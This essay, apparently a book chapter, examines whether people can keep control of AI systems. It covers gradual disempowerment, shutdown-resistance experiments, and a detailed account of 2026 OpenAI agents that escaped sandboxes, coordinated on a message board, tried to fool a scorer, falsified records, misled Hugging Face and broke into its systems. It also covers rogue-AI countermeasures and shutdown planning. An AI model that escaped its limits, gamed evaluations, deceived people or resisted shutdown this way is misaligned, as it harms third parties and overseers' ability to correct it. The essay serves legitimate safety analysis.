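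In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales argues that whether humans must lose power when AI systems gain it depends on the kind of power. Power over somebody is the ability to make that person do what she otherwise would not, and when it is illegitimate, someone always loses by it. But one person can gain power to do things without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more, and the patients who recover can do more too. Arguments that AI systems will seek power are mostly about money, tools and other means of getting things done, so they do not show by themselves that humans will lose anything.

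Bales distinguishes three ways in which humans could be worse off:

- Domination: AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- Incapacitation: people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example because they cannot get food or shelter.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

Humans could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. Bales imagines humans living well on Earth but having no say in the civilisation that AI systems build across the rest of the galaxy. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar distinction between relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but decide less, and absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

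Bales deliberately set the gradual case aside and wrote about AI systems that seize power. He found the more radical outcomes most plausible if some systems had goals of enormous scope, and he considered the arguments for expecting such goals speculative. The agents in the hardware chain have no such goals. But he allowed in his notes that many systems with modest goals might together have the same effect, just as a plague of locusts can strip an area although each insect eats little.

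Proponents of the gradual view therefore have to explain how small gains by many systems add up to a large human loss. They can explain disenfranchisement fairly well. A buyer's influence over her employer depends on how badly the employer needs her, so she loses influence once an agent can do her job, even though the agent has taken nothing from her and has no power over her. If this happened to nearly everyone, people's bargaining power would fall across the whole economy, even if no AI system sought power.

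The loss of bargaining power alone does not imply that people would be incapacitated. That could happen, but only if they also lost the land, shares and votes they already have, or found that these no longer protected them, and if governments failed to share the new wealth.

### Loyal advisers

Voters and owners could use AI to notice this drift. A citizen might ask an AI adviser to read a 900-page bill and explain which of her rights it would weaken. Before the hardware chain gave up purchasing, its owner might have asked what it would cost to take it back. If such advisers were loyal and as capable as the systems they examined, the complexity of those systems would be much less of an obstacle. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests and can keep up with other AI systems.

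It may be hard to know which AI advisers are loyal. AI Impacts quotes a comparison by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. He has no adult allies, and he cannot tell from interviews and references which applicants are honest. People are better placed than this child because they can test AI advisers and check one developer's against another's, though the advisers may recognise a test or share the same faults.

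But suppose that every adviser is loyal. The owner of the hardware chain asks her AI adviser whether to hand purchasing over to AI, and it correctly tells her that the chain will go bankrupt if she doesn't, because her rivals already have. Each rival's adviser gives the same advice. Kulveit and colleagues stress that society can drift in this way even while every AI system does what its user asked. To keep human buyers, the owners would need to act together, and their advisers could draft an agreement within minutes. But an agreement between competitors to keep their costs up may well be illegal, so they would need a law. A country that passed one might then fall behind others that did not.

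Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kulveit and colleagues are too deterministic and that people would resist more than they suggest. In his view, their feedback loops only make things worse, and people in their scenario mostly look on. He points out that English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have gone on strike over AI. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to develop differently because their institutions differ, whereas Kulveit and colleagues predict a global and permanent loss of influence.

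He is probably right that the path will be less smooth than they describe. His examples show that people resist, but not that they succeed, and he acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect. He also expects people whose jobs depend on AI companies to form a powerful group that defends those companies, which would add to the momentum. The screenwriters did win limits on the use of AI in 2023, but the studios still needed people to write scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this kind of leverage.

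People are most likely to keep control if they act while employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers. But at that stage wages may be rising and most of the harm may still lie ahead, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, what share of national income AI earns, and how complicated laws are becoming. These figures could give people a reason to act before the harm is obvious. However, companies would have to disclose how they make decisions, and few will volunteer to.

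## Do capable AI systems resist being stopped?

People could give control away gradually without any machine resisting them, but the argument that control is impossible depends on machines resisting. It assumes that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep running. Researchers have looked for such resistance in small experiments where a model learns that it is about to be switched off. In the summer of 2026, an accident at OpenAI provided evidence on a much larger scale.

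### Experiments with a shutdown script

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a Californian nonprofit, published the best-known experiments in 2025. They had models answer a series of questions, fetching each one by running a command. Partway through, the model learned that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. As Thorstad explains, a model counted as resisting if it still answered later questions, which it could do only if the script failed to shut it down.

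Palisade ran the exercise both with and without an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues concluded that some leading systems can resist shutdown in some situations, and that this resistance may be difficult to eliminate. Thorstad accepts that some current systems have resisted, but thinks most of the results for twelve of the models could well be evidence against widespread resistance.

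A rival explanation is that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. They had a set of questions to answer and were then notified what would happen if they carried on, but not that anybody wanted them to stop. Developers train models to get past obstacles such as missing files and crashed programs, and a model might treat the script as another obstacle, without meaning to defy anyone.

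Experimenters can test whether confusion explains a model's interference by telling it that allowing the shutdown matters more than finishing the questions. If it still interferes, confusion becomes a much weaker explanation. Thorstad does not consider the existing results strong evidence about cases where both the shutdown request and the reasons for it are clear. Both are clear when an engineer tells the dental software company's billing agent to stop because it is refunding the wrong customers. But people sometimes have to stop a system before they can explain why, so a model that stops only when it understands the reason would still be hard to control.

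A small experiment can also miss resistance that is rare. If a model resists in 3% of runs, there is about a 5% chance that it won't resist in any of 100 runs (0.97^100). A developer that ran 10,000 copies of the model would expect about 300 to resist.

The UN Panel's preliminary report found that some AI systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, according to the news outlet Rudaw. The fear of catastrophe rests on a much stronger claim. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that they will resist when this would cause an existential catastrophe. Experiments in which a model keeps answering questions give some support to the first claim but very little to the second.

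### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The accident began with a task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was training agents in sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to keep a program away from other systems. The agents could fetch software from a shared internal store. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on the internet, which it could not reach. The agent tried for a long time to get out of its sandbox through the software store, failed, and left a file there.

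On 12 May another agent was missing a file and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, until the store became a message board. By 26 May, agents were using information from the board to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and some of the forbidden internet access.

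The next signs came from ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to see the most its models could do. On 26 June, agents in this evaluation gained administrator access to the software store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The agents kept using the store so heavily that it broke down on 4 July.

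On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken over the store. They took it offline and withdrew the agents' access. By the next day they had rebuilt the store, blocked the known weaknesses and got it running again. But the leaders of the response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered that the agents were communicating. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

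Just after midnight on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and later that day they set up a new message board. Many of them ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board and internet access were available. OpenAI had also trained this model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. It never meant to release the model.

The fullest account of the next few days is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of what individual agents had written and done. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, and about 1,200 of them used the new board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

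On 10 July an agent gained access to some Hugging Face users' accounts and shared it with the other agents. On 11 July agents began running commands on Hugging Face's own systems. About 700 eventually took part, and they downloaded four private collections of the company's code. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once. All eleven agents that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped by early that morning. METR suspects an outside process ended the runs but does not know which one. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

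When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it knew an AI agent system was responsible but not which model was involved, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's responders back to ExploitGym. That day, agents running on a different internal model had regained administrator access to the store, using material the earlier agents had left there. The responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen login details and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI blocked the evaluation completely and, on 21 July, disclosed its part in the attack. On 23 July, staff reported that they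 had shut down everything running on that family of research models. On 29 July they found another version still running and shut it down.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI and METR agree that the agents were trying to pass the evaluation. An agent with an impossible task could do so only by cheating. Across many attempts, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

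OpenAI reports that the agents searched online for solutions. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the answers for all their tasks. But they had read a research paper about ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each answer, so they attacked another company to get around that check. OpenAI had not included the check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

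The two accounts of the agents' motives overlap. METR used AI to classify why 100 agents joined the attack in its busiest hour. METR found that 97 expressed interest in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or other agents' work, but it did not have time to check these results carefully. Fortune (2026) reports that a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own account said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

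Agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the attack malicious and did not take part. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. These statements come from the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes before acting, which may not fully explain its actions.

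OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded similar behaviour in training. In one task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular last-updated time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over part of the training. Because going beyond the intended tools had repeatedly worked in training, the agents could learn to do it without valuing power for its own sake.

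The results may not apply to products customers use. In preliminary tests, the safety instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its coding product cut the agents' tendency to break into systems outside their task to less than 1% of its earlier level. But OpenAI devised the test after the attack, when it already knew what to look for.

### Noticing the problem and stopping it

OpenAI first saw signs of the behaviour about 55 days before it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signs could have led to an earlier response. It also says the system it now uses to monitor chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

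Such monitoring works only while agents write down what they are planning. METR found that agents often looked for ways around automated security checks but rarely mentioned hiding from people. About 7% of the agents had falsified small parts of their own records, apparently as tests. METR had too much material to read without help, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, though that was also one of the two models in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

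The responders could stop the agents once they decided to, but they had difficulty recognising that they should and then finding everything that was still running. In the terms of the UN Panel's definition, OpenAI failed for days to direct or constrain its agents but could still stop them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns in its September brief on the incident that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. The brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen.

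These agents were also easy to notice because they overloaded the software store and set off several alerts. A smaller group that used the store lightly might have gone unnoticed for longer, even if it was no more capable.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

Many agents on the board ran experiments that could end their own runs, which does not look like a strong desire to survive. One accepted what another agent called "permadeath" and agreed to disable a program it needed for its task, because the result might help the others. Another agreed to end its run early for a similar experiment, though it had much of its computing allowance left. It noted, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that had helped to start the board passed its notes to a newcomer with a larger allowance.

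This does fit the idea that agents value staying on only as a means to an end. Many of the volunteers thought they had already disqualified themselves by obtaining the answer in a forbidden way, so they had little to gain by continuing. METR also found an agent that hesitated to give up its remaining allowance but appears to have decided that the information was worth more to the others.

The same reasoning could make a group harder to stop than any of its members. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing if it continues, and giving up its run would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. Stopping would lose the agent 0.02 expected passes and gain the others 3. If it cares about the group's total, it will volunteer to stop. But switching off all 301 agents would remove every remaining chance of success, so the same agent would have a reason to object.

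The incident did not test whether the agents would resist being stopped, because nobody at OpenAI asked them to stop and waited to see whether they would. METR did not check exactly how the runs that stopped on 12 July had ended. When Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents, some noticed that they had lost access and decided to wait, while one considered trying to get new access. Losing access to another company's computers also differs from being switched off, because an agent can keep working on its task without them.

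### Persuading the person at the switch

Hinton fears that a superintelligent system would talk people out of switching it off. The incident provides very little evidence about this, because no agent is known to have tried to influence the OpenAI on-call staff who let the run continue on 27 June.

The agents persuaded one another. One told a reluctant volunteer that it had already disqualified itself and that its experiment would "save hundreds" of others. But these agents mostly ran on the same model and were inclined to help their peers, so their success is weak evidence of how they would fare with a sceptical engineer. They mostly avoided writing to people. One agent with access to an email account considered asking a researcher for private data, but first asked the board for permission. It dropped the idea when another agent refused, considering this social engineering (manipulating people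 to get past security). But other agents wrote misleading descriptions to make files they submitted to Hugging Face look harmless.

Experiments in which an AI system wins a debate or persuades people to donate money don't measure whether it could persuade an engineer not to shut it down. The participants lose little or nothing by being persuaded, whereas the engineer has instructions to follow and colleagues to consult, and knows that the system may have a reason to mislead her.

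In another way, though, her case is easier for the system, because it only has to make her wait. Suppose she will stop the billing agent if she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is doing serious harm, and from the evidence so far she estimates 15%. An explanation that lowers her estimate to 9% would keep the agent running, even though she still suspects it. The agent might also truthfully tell her that stopping it would leave 200 customers without their refunds.

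A more relevant experiment would put people in charge of a working system, pay them to stop it when it misbehaves, and let the system argue against being stopped. Researchers could then compare a single operator with a pair who must both agree to keep the system running. The second operator would help most if she had not heard the system's arguments.

### Side effect or stable aim

A system might resist shutdown just to finish its task, or because staying on has become a goal in itself. Palisade's basic experiment cannot easily distinguish these explanations, because the model always has questions left to answer. Similar tests on the billing agent could vary how much a shutdown would interfere with its task.

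| When the engineer tries to stop it | Resistance as a side effect of the task | Staying on as an aim in itself |
|---|---|---|
| Half the complaints are still open | It may resist | It resists |
| It has closed every complaint | It stops | It resists |
| An equally good agent will take over at once | It stops | It resists |
| Shutting down would close more complaints than staying on | It helps to shut itself down | It leaves complaints open to stay on |

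The last case is the most informative because the two motives would lead an agent to act in opposite ways. The volunteers at OpenAI came close to this case when they risked ending their runs to help the others cheat. Experimenters would also need to test it on a whole group, since an agent might willingly stop if it expected other copies to continue.

A single set of tests would not settle the question, because a capable model might recognise a test and behave differently elsewhere. The distinction also matters less for a task that never ends. If the company tells its agent to keep the number of open complaints as low as possible, the agent always has more to do, so resistance that is only a side effect of pursuing the task could last as long as the agent does.

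The two motives call for different remedies. If an agent resists only to finish its work, developers can give it full credit for stopping when told to, though the shutdown-button models showed that such a reward is hard to set correctly. The reward would do little to deter an agent that wants to stay on regardless of its score.

Training could also turn the first motive into the second if it keeps rewarding agents for avoiding shutdown. Developers could check for this by regularly including tasks in which avoiding shutdown earns nothing. If agents resisted more and more often even in those tasks, their resistance would no longer be just a way of finishing the work.

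## What switching a system off leaves behind

Shutting down an AI system can leave other copies running, leave its earlier effects in place, and deprive people of a service they rely on. Days after OpenAI's staff reported shutting down the research models behind the Hugging Face attack, they found another version still running. The shutdown also did nothing about the private code that the agents had already downloaded. Nobody depended on those agents, but many people depend on the AI systems that businesses use, and would lose a service if those systems were shut down.

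### Copies that are still running

Who controls the machines mostly determines how hard it is to stop every copy. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, divides AI systems into three levels, NDTV reports. At the first level, one operator controls the whole system, and an emergency shutdown is possible in theory and in practice. At the other two levels, which are decentralised, programs have permission to act on other software, files and machines, and stopping everything is much harder.

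The dental software company's billing agent starts at the first level. Suppose a chain of clinics then lets the agent install a small program on the chain's computers to read invoices. The engineer can still stop the agent, but only the chain can remove the program. In a fully decentralised case, the program might have spread to machines whose owners have never heard of the dental software company, and the engineer would not know whom to ask to remove it.

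Good engineering can make a system harder to switch off. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay based on a conversation at the British Foreign Office, points out that software engineers consider it a serious flaw if one broken part can bring down a whole service. They spread important services over many machines, and even plan for somebody pulling out the power supply. A service built to survive a fire in one data centre will also survive an official switching that data centre off.

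A search that finds almost every copy may not be enough. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and searchers have a 99% chance of finding each one. They will miss ten on average, and their chance of finding all 1,000 is about 0.004% (0.99 to the power of 1,000). Ten leftover copies of an ordinary program may not matter much, but if the program can copy itself, there could soon be a thousand again.

Large AI models are easier to find than ordinary computer worms because they need a lot of computing power. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so holding it in memory requires at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few places have such chips, and the owners can check what is running on them. But a model with eight billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on a laptop.

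### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them the way a carmaker recalls a faulty car, because it has no list of everyone who holds a copy. It can delete the files from its own website and withdraw the licence, but copies on other people's disks will work as well as before, even without an internet connection. The developer could supply the model with software that asks for permission before running it, but users could run the weights with different software.

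In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA language model to approved researchers but did not release them to the public. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the internet forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people went on sharing and modifying the model.

Developers and governments can still make a published model harder to use. Hosting sites can remove it, data centres can refuse to run it, and most businesses would stop using a model that a court had banned. That would leave it mainly with people willing to break the law.

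How much this matters depends on what the model can do. A model that can break into computers becomes less dangerous as defenders repair the weaknesses it can find, unless somebody trains it further. But if a model can explain how to make a poison, the explanation will work just as well in ten years.

### Fighting a rogue AI everywhere at once

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three ways the United States might be able to respond quickly and alone to a rogue AI. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, assumes an extreme case in which copies of the AI have spread or soon will spread across the globe, can survive without people to maintain them, and threaten humanity or the US government with imminent catastrophe.

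| Response | What it would do | Damage to people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear explosions high above the Earth damage electronics on the ground | Loss of electricity and communications, and possibly nuclear war | Buildings may protect the computers |
| Internet shutdown | Stops the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating | Disruption to finance, public safety, traffic control and industry | The AI may find other routes |
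| Specialised AI tools | Take computing power away from the rogue AI, or hunt down its copies | Unintended damage, possibly from a second system out of control | The rogue AI may defeat them |

The electromagnetic pulse from one nuclear explosion would be strong enough to damage electronics only over about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. The United States would need about 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land, and a windowless building with metal walls would reduce the field inside to a tenth of its strength. Other nuclear powers would probably think they were under attack. Vermeer also warns that people might destroy the computers and power supplies they needed to fight the AI, while the AI recovered from protected backups.

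Shutting down the internet would be difficult because it has no central switch. The easiest target may be the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run its root servers. But many other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day if those servers shut down. A capable AI system could also use the numerical addresses directly.

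Physically disconnecting the network would be more thorough. The internet has over 1,500 exchange points, where networks join, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, though satellites and private links would remain. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine, and organise that work without the internet.

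Vermeer finds the specialised AI tools more likely to work, but highly speculative. A program that hunted the rogue AI could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge for computing power. But a program with enough independence to win might itself escape human control, and strict limits might cause it to lose. The other kind of tool would multiply and use up computing power that the rogue AI needed. A built-in kill switch could halt this tool once the crisis was over, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

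These results are discouraging, but only for the extreme case Vermeer assumes. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and thinks these would probably be the better option if people knew where the AI was running. Today's AI systems also depend on people to maintain their chips and power stations. His assessment is a strong argument for preparing before an AI system spreads, as he recommends, but it doesn't show that people could never stop one that had escaped.

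### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Even if no copies survive, the harm a system does depends on how long people take to stop it and on what happens afterwards. A simple formula for the total harm is

H = r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃) + P

Here r is the harm done per minute. The three times are how long people take to detect the problem, decide what to do, and do it. P is the harm that persists or develops after the system has stopped.

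Knight Capital, an American trading firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, is a well-documented example. On 1 August 2012, its automated system sent millions of unintended orders. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explained how this happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had been installing new code on eight servers, but a technician missed one, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on this function, so orders with the signal switched it on again. The function divided a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once the customer had all the shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares, and nobody had tested the function since. When 212 small customer orders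 arrived, the server kept trading and made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10 million for each of those minutes. Staff needed very little of that time to notice that something was wrong. Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened at 9:30. Knight's computers had sent 97 emails about the fault before then, starting at about 8:01, but staff did not usually read messages of that type.

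Knight spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the system kept trading. To fix the problem, its engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made things worse, because those servers also contained the old function, and incoming orders now switched it on there too. The SEC found that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. If losses had built up at a constant rate, disconnecting the system after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million. The actual figure might well have been lower, because the failed repair came later.

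An automatic limit would have stopped the orders much faster. The mistaken trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected this limit to anything that could stop the orders. The account was filling at an average of about $148 million a minute, so it would have reached the limit in about a second.

When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost the $460 million on these positions, about 7 cents per dollar, so the figure of $10 million a minute can mislead readers about when Knight lost the money. Some of the loss belongs under P, because stopping the orders kept the positions from growing but did not get rid of them. The positions pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital’s massive trading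 error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

Knight's mistaken trades also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, those trades made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%. Some investors got better prices than they otherwise would have, and others got worse ones.

The formula assumes that r is constant, which is roughly reasonable for a single faulty system but badly wrong for one that spreads. If a worm starts on one machine and the number of infected machines doubles every ten minutes, 64 machines will be infected after an hour and 4,096 after two. Halving the response time at Knight might have saved about half the money, but stopping this worm after one hour instead of two would prevent 98% of the infections.

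### Why some effects can be undone

A five-second pause in trading was enough to stop the fall in prices during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. An investment firm's program sold about 35,000 contracts on an American share index, worth about $1.9 billion, in 13 minutes. Prices fell rapidly until the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the contracts at 2:45:28 in the afternoon. By the time trading resumed, more buyers had appeared and prices stabilised, according to the official report quoted in Mother Jones (2010).

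The pause did not switch off the program that was selling. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program kept selling until 2:51, by which time the market was rising. The exchange could deal with the fall without finding its cause because all the programs had to trade through the exchange.

Other safety stops made matters worse that afternoon. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares held back after their own systems reached safety thresholds. With so few left in the market, some shares traded for less than a penny and others for as much as $100,000. Stopping was sensible for each firm, but other investors depended on those firms to trade.

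After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those just before the crash. They could do this because they had a record of every trade, the authority to cancel it, and enough time, since shares and money took three days to change hands in those days. But cancelling a trade can hurt people who have already acted on it. Somebody who bought a share for a penny and sold it for $20 an hour later could have the purchase cancelled but still owe the share to the next buyer.

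Knight's trades were just as well recorded, but the exchanges cancelled them only in the six stocks whose prices had moved the most. After the Flash Crash, regulators had approved stricter rules on cancellation so that traders would know in advance which trades would stand. The people who had traded with Knight wanted to keep their gains, and under those rules most of them could. So whether an effect is reversible can depend on the law as well as on technology.

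In May 2017, the WannaCry worm locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment to unlock them. Before doing any damage, each copy tried to contact a particular web address, and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that nobody owned the address and registered it, without realising at first that this would work as a kill switch. The kill switch greatly slowed the spread by stopping new copies that could reach the address, but it did not unlock the files the worm had already locked.

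For some victims, switching off the computer made recovery harder. French researchers wrote tools that could sometimes recover the key to the files from the memory of older Windows machines, but only if nobody had restarted the machine. Otherwise, victims needed a backup that the worm had not reached.

Restoring a backup doesn't help once someone has learned a secret. Hugging Face can change its passwords, but it can't make people forget any private code they have read.

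Designers can make more effects reversible by delaying them. Suppose the billing agent sends 100 messages an hour, and the dental software company's email system holds each one for two hours. If the agent goes wrong and the engineer stops it within two hours, she can delete every bad message before it leaves. If she takes nine hours, 700 will have gone out instead of 900. With a delay of h hours, r × (T − h) bad messages go out, or none if h is longer than T, where r is now the number of messages per hour and T is the total time she takes to stop the agent. But delays also slow the service, and a trading firm like Knight could not hold its customers' orders for two hours.

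### When people depend on the system

Cutting off an AI system's computing power also stops legitimate work, as Papernot warned. The more precisely people can locate the problem, the less legitimate work they have to stop. If one customer's agent is attacking other companies, the developer can close that customer's account without affecting anyone else. If the developer knows only that some agent in a data centre is responsible, it may have to stop them all, including one that a hospital uses to book operations.

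The cost of lost work can delay a decision to shut a system down. Suppose a group of hospitals suspects a fault in its AI system. In this invented example, shutting the system down would cost £20 million in cancelled operations and other disruption, while leaving a faulty system running would do £100 million of harm. If the hospitals compare only the expected costs, they should shut it down only if they think the chance of a fault is above 20%. Waiting for stronger evidence lengthens the time to decide in the formula, so a faulty system does more harm before anybody stops it.

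People who stand to lose from a shutdown also have a reason to oppose it. *Can't we just unplug it?* predicts that emotional dependence may produce as much of this opposition as economic dependence, and warns against letting people come to see AI systems as friends or partners. In August 2025, when OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT, it removed an older model, GPT-4o. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a companion, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers, without any resistance from the model itself.

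Organisations can be just as reluctant to give up a system. When Microsoft stopped supporting Windows XP in 2014, the British government paid about £5.5 million for another year of security updates because many public bodies still used it. Old equipment and software often work with only one operating system, which is an everyday form of technological momentum. Paying was probably sensible, since public computers would otherwise have been left unprotected, but it also let those bodies put off replacing the computers for another year.

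### Making a shutdown cheaper

Preparation can make a shutdown less expensive, even when hospitals depend on the system. Suppose the hospitals keep paper forms and enough trained staff to manage for a few days, and this reduces the cost of a shutdown from £20 million to £2 million. They should then stop the system if they think there is more than a 2% chance that it is faulty. This lets them act on much weaker evidence, and therefore sooner.

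Electricity network operators can stop part of a service to save the rest. If supply suddenly falls well below demand, the whole network can collapse, so engineers install equipment that automatically disconnects groups of customers in stages. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a British power line, and a wind farm and a gas power station lost output. The equipment cut off about a million customers, or roughly 5% of demand. The rest of the network kept working, and everyone had power again within about 45 minutes.

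The railways took much longer to recover. The disturbance had caused some modern trains around London to shut down automatically, and drivers could not restart all of them. Passengers waited for hours while technicians travelled to the stranded trains. A shutdown plan therefore also needs to cover how to restart the system.

Hospitals could stop an AI system in stages. They might first remove its permission to change prescriptions, then let staff take over appointments, and switch off the whole system only when the wards were ready. This is slower than cutting the power, so they would need to remove the most dangerous permissions immediately. It also works only if the system stays within its permissions, so the hospitals would still need a way to cut it off completely.

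*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a fallback must also be independent of the failure it is meant to handle. At the Fukushima nuclear power station in 2011, the reactors that were running shut down automatically after an earthquake, but their fuel stayed hot and needed cooling. The tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators. One generator on higher ground survived and kept two of the six reactors cool, while three other reactors melted down. Similarly, a second AI agent is a poor backup for the first if both run on the same faulty model. Paper forms are slower, but the model's fault would not affect them.

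A fallback may also fail if nobody has practised using it. WannaCry disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, some of which had shut down their own email and other systems as a precaution. Britain's National Audit Office found that the health department had a plan for such an attack but had not tested it locally, and at first it was unclear who should lead the response.

Governments have started to practise for AI emergencies. In an exercise that RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes, participants played senior American officials recommending a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of the main things they needed to know was who was behind the attack, to decide how to respond internationally. Such an exercise can show what information officials would need, but it does not test whether a particular hospital can work without its computers.

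Practising with real systems has its own risks. In October 2011 Knight tested its disaster recovery over a weekend, and on Monday one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data, costing the firm nearly $7.5 million. The SEC criticised Knight for fixing only that problem afterwards, without asking whether its systems could send other mistaken orders.

Regular practice at working without an AI system need not disrupt service much. A hospital that switched its system off for one day every three months would lose only about 1% of the time it could use it. It could start with a quiet ward and extra staff, and would find out which jobs nobody remembered how to do.

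## Who can order an advanced AI system to stop?

A hospital that has practised working without its AI system still needs somebody to order the shutdown. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI could have ended an evaluation of AI agents, but its on-call staff advised that this was unnecessary. Two weeks later, agents in that evaluation broke into Hugging Face.

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish whether people can monitor, constrain or stop a system (technical control) from whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that they should (institutional control). OpenAI's staff did not have enough information. The dental software company's engineer might have all the information she needs but lack independence, if her bonus depends on how many complaints the billing agent closes.

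### A test for institutional control

Institutional control is easy to claim, so Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test. They want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier systems to publish an answer with four parts: the name of the person who can stop the system, the date when the arrangement began, a number that somebody else could measure, and a stop that people have either used or tested in front of independent observers. If nobody has done either, the answer should include that fact. "Humans oversee all our AI systems" would fail the test because it contains none of the four parts. The dental software company could name its engineer, give 1 March as the date she got the authority, and report that she had used it twice and that the last drill took four minutes.

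The number of times a company stops its AI agent is easy to misread, because frequent stops may mean that the staff are watchful or that the agent is bad. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore think it is more informative to count the decisions that changed after someone challenged them, though a company could inflate that count by encouraging trivial challenges.

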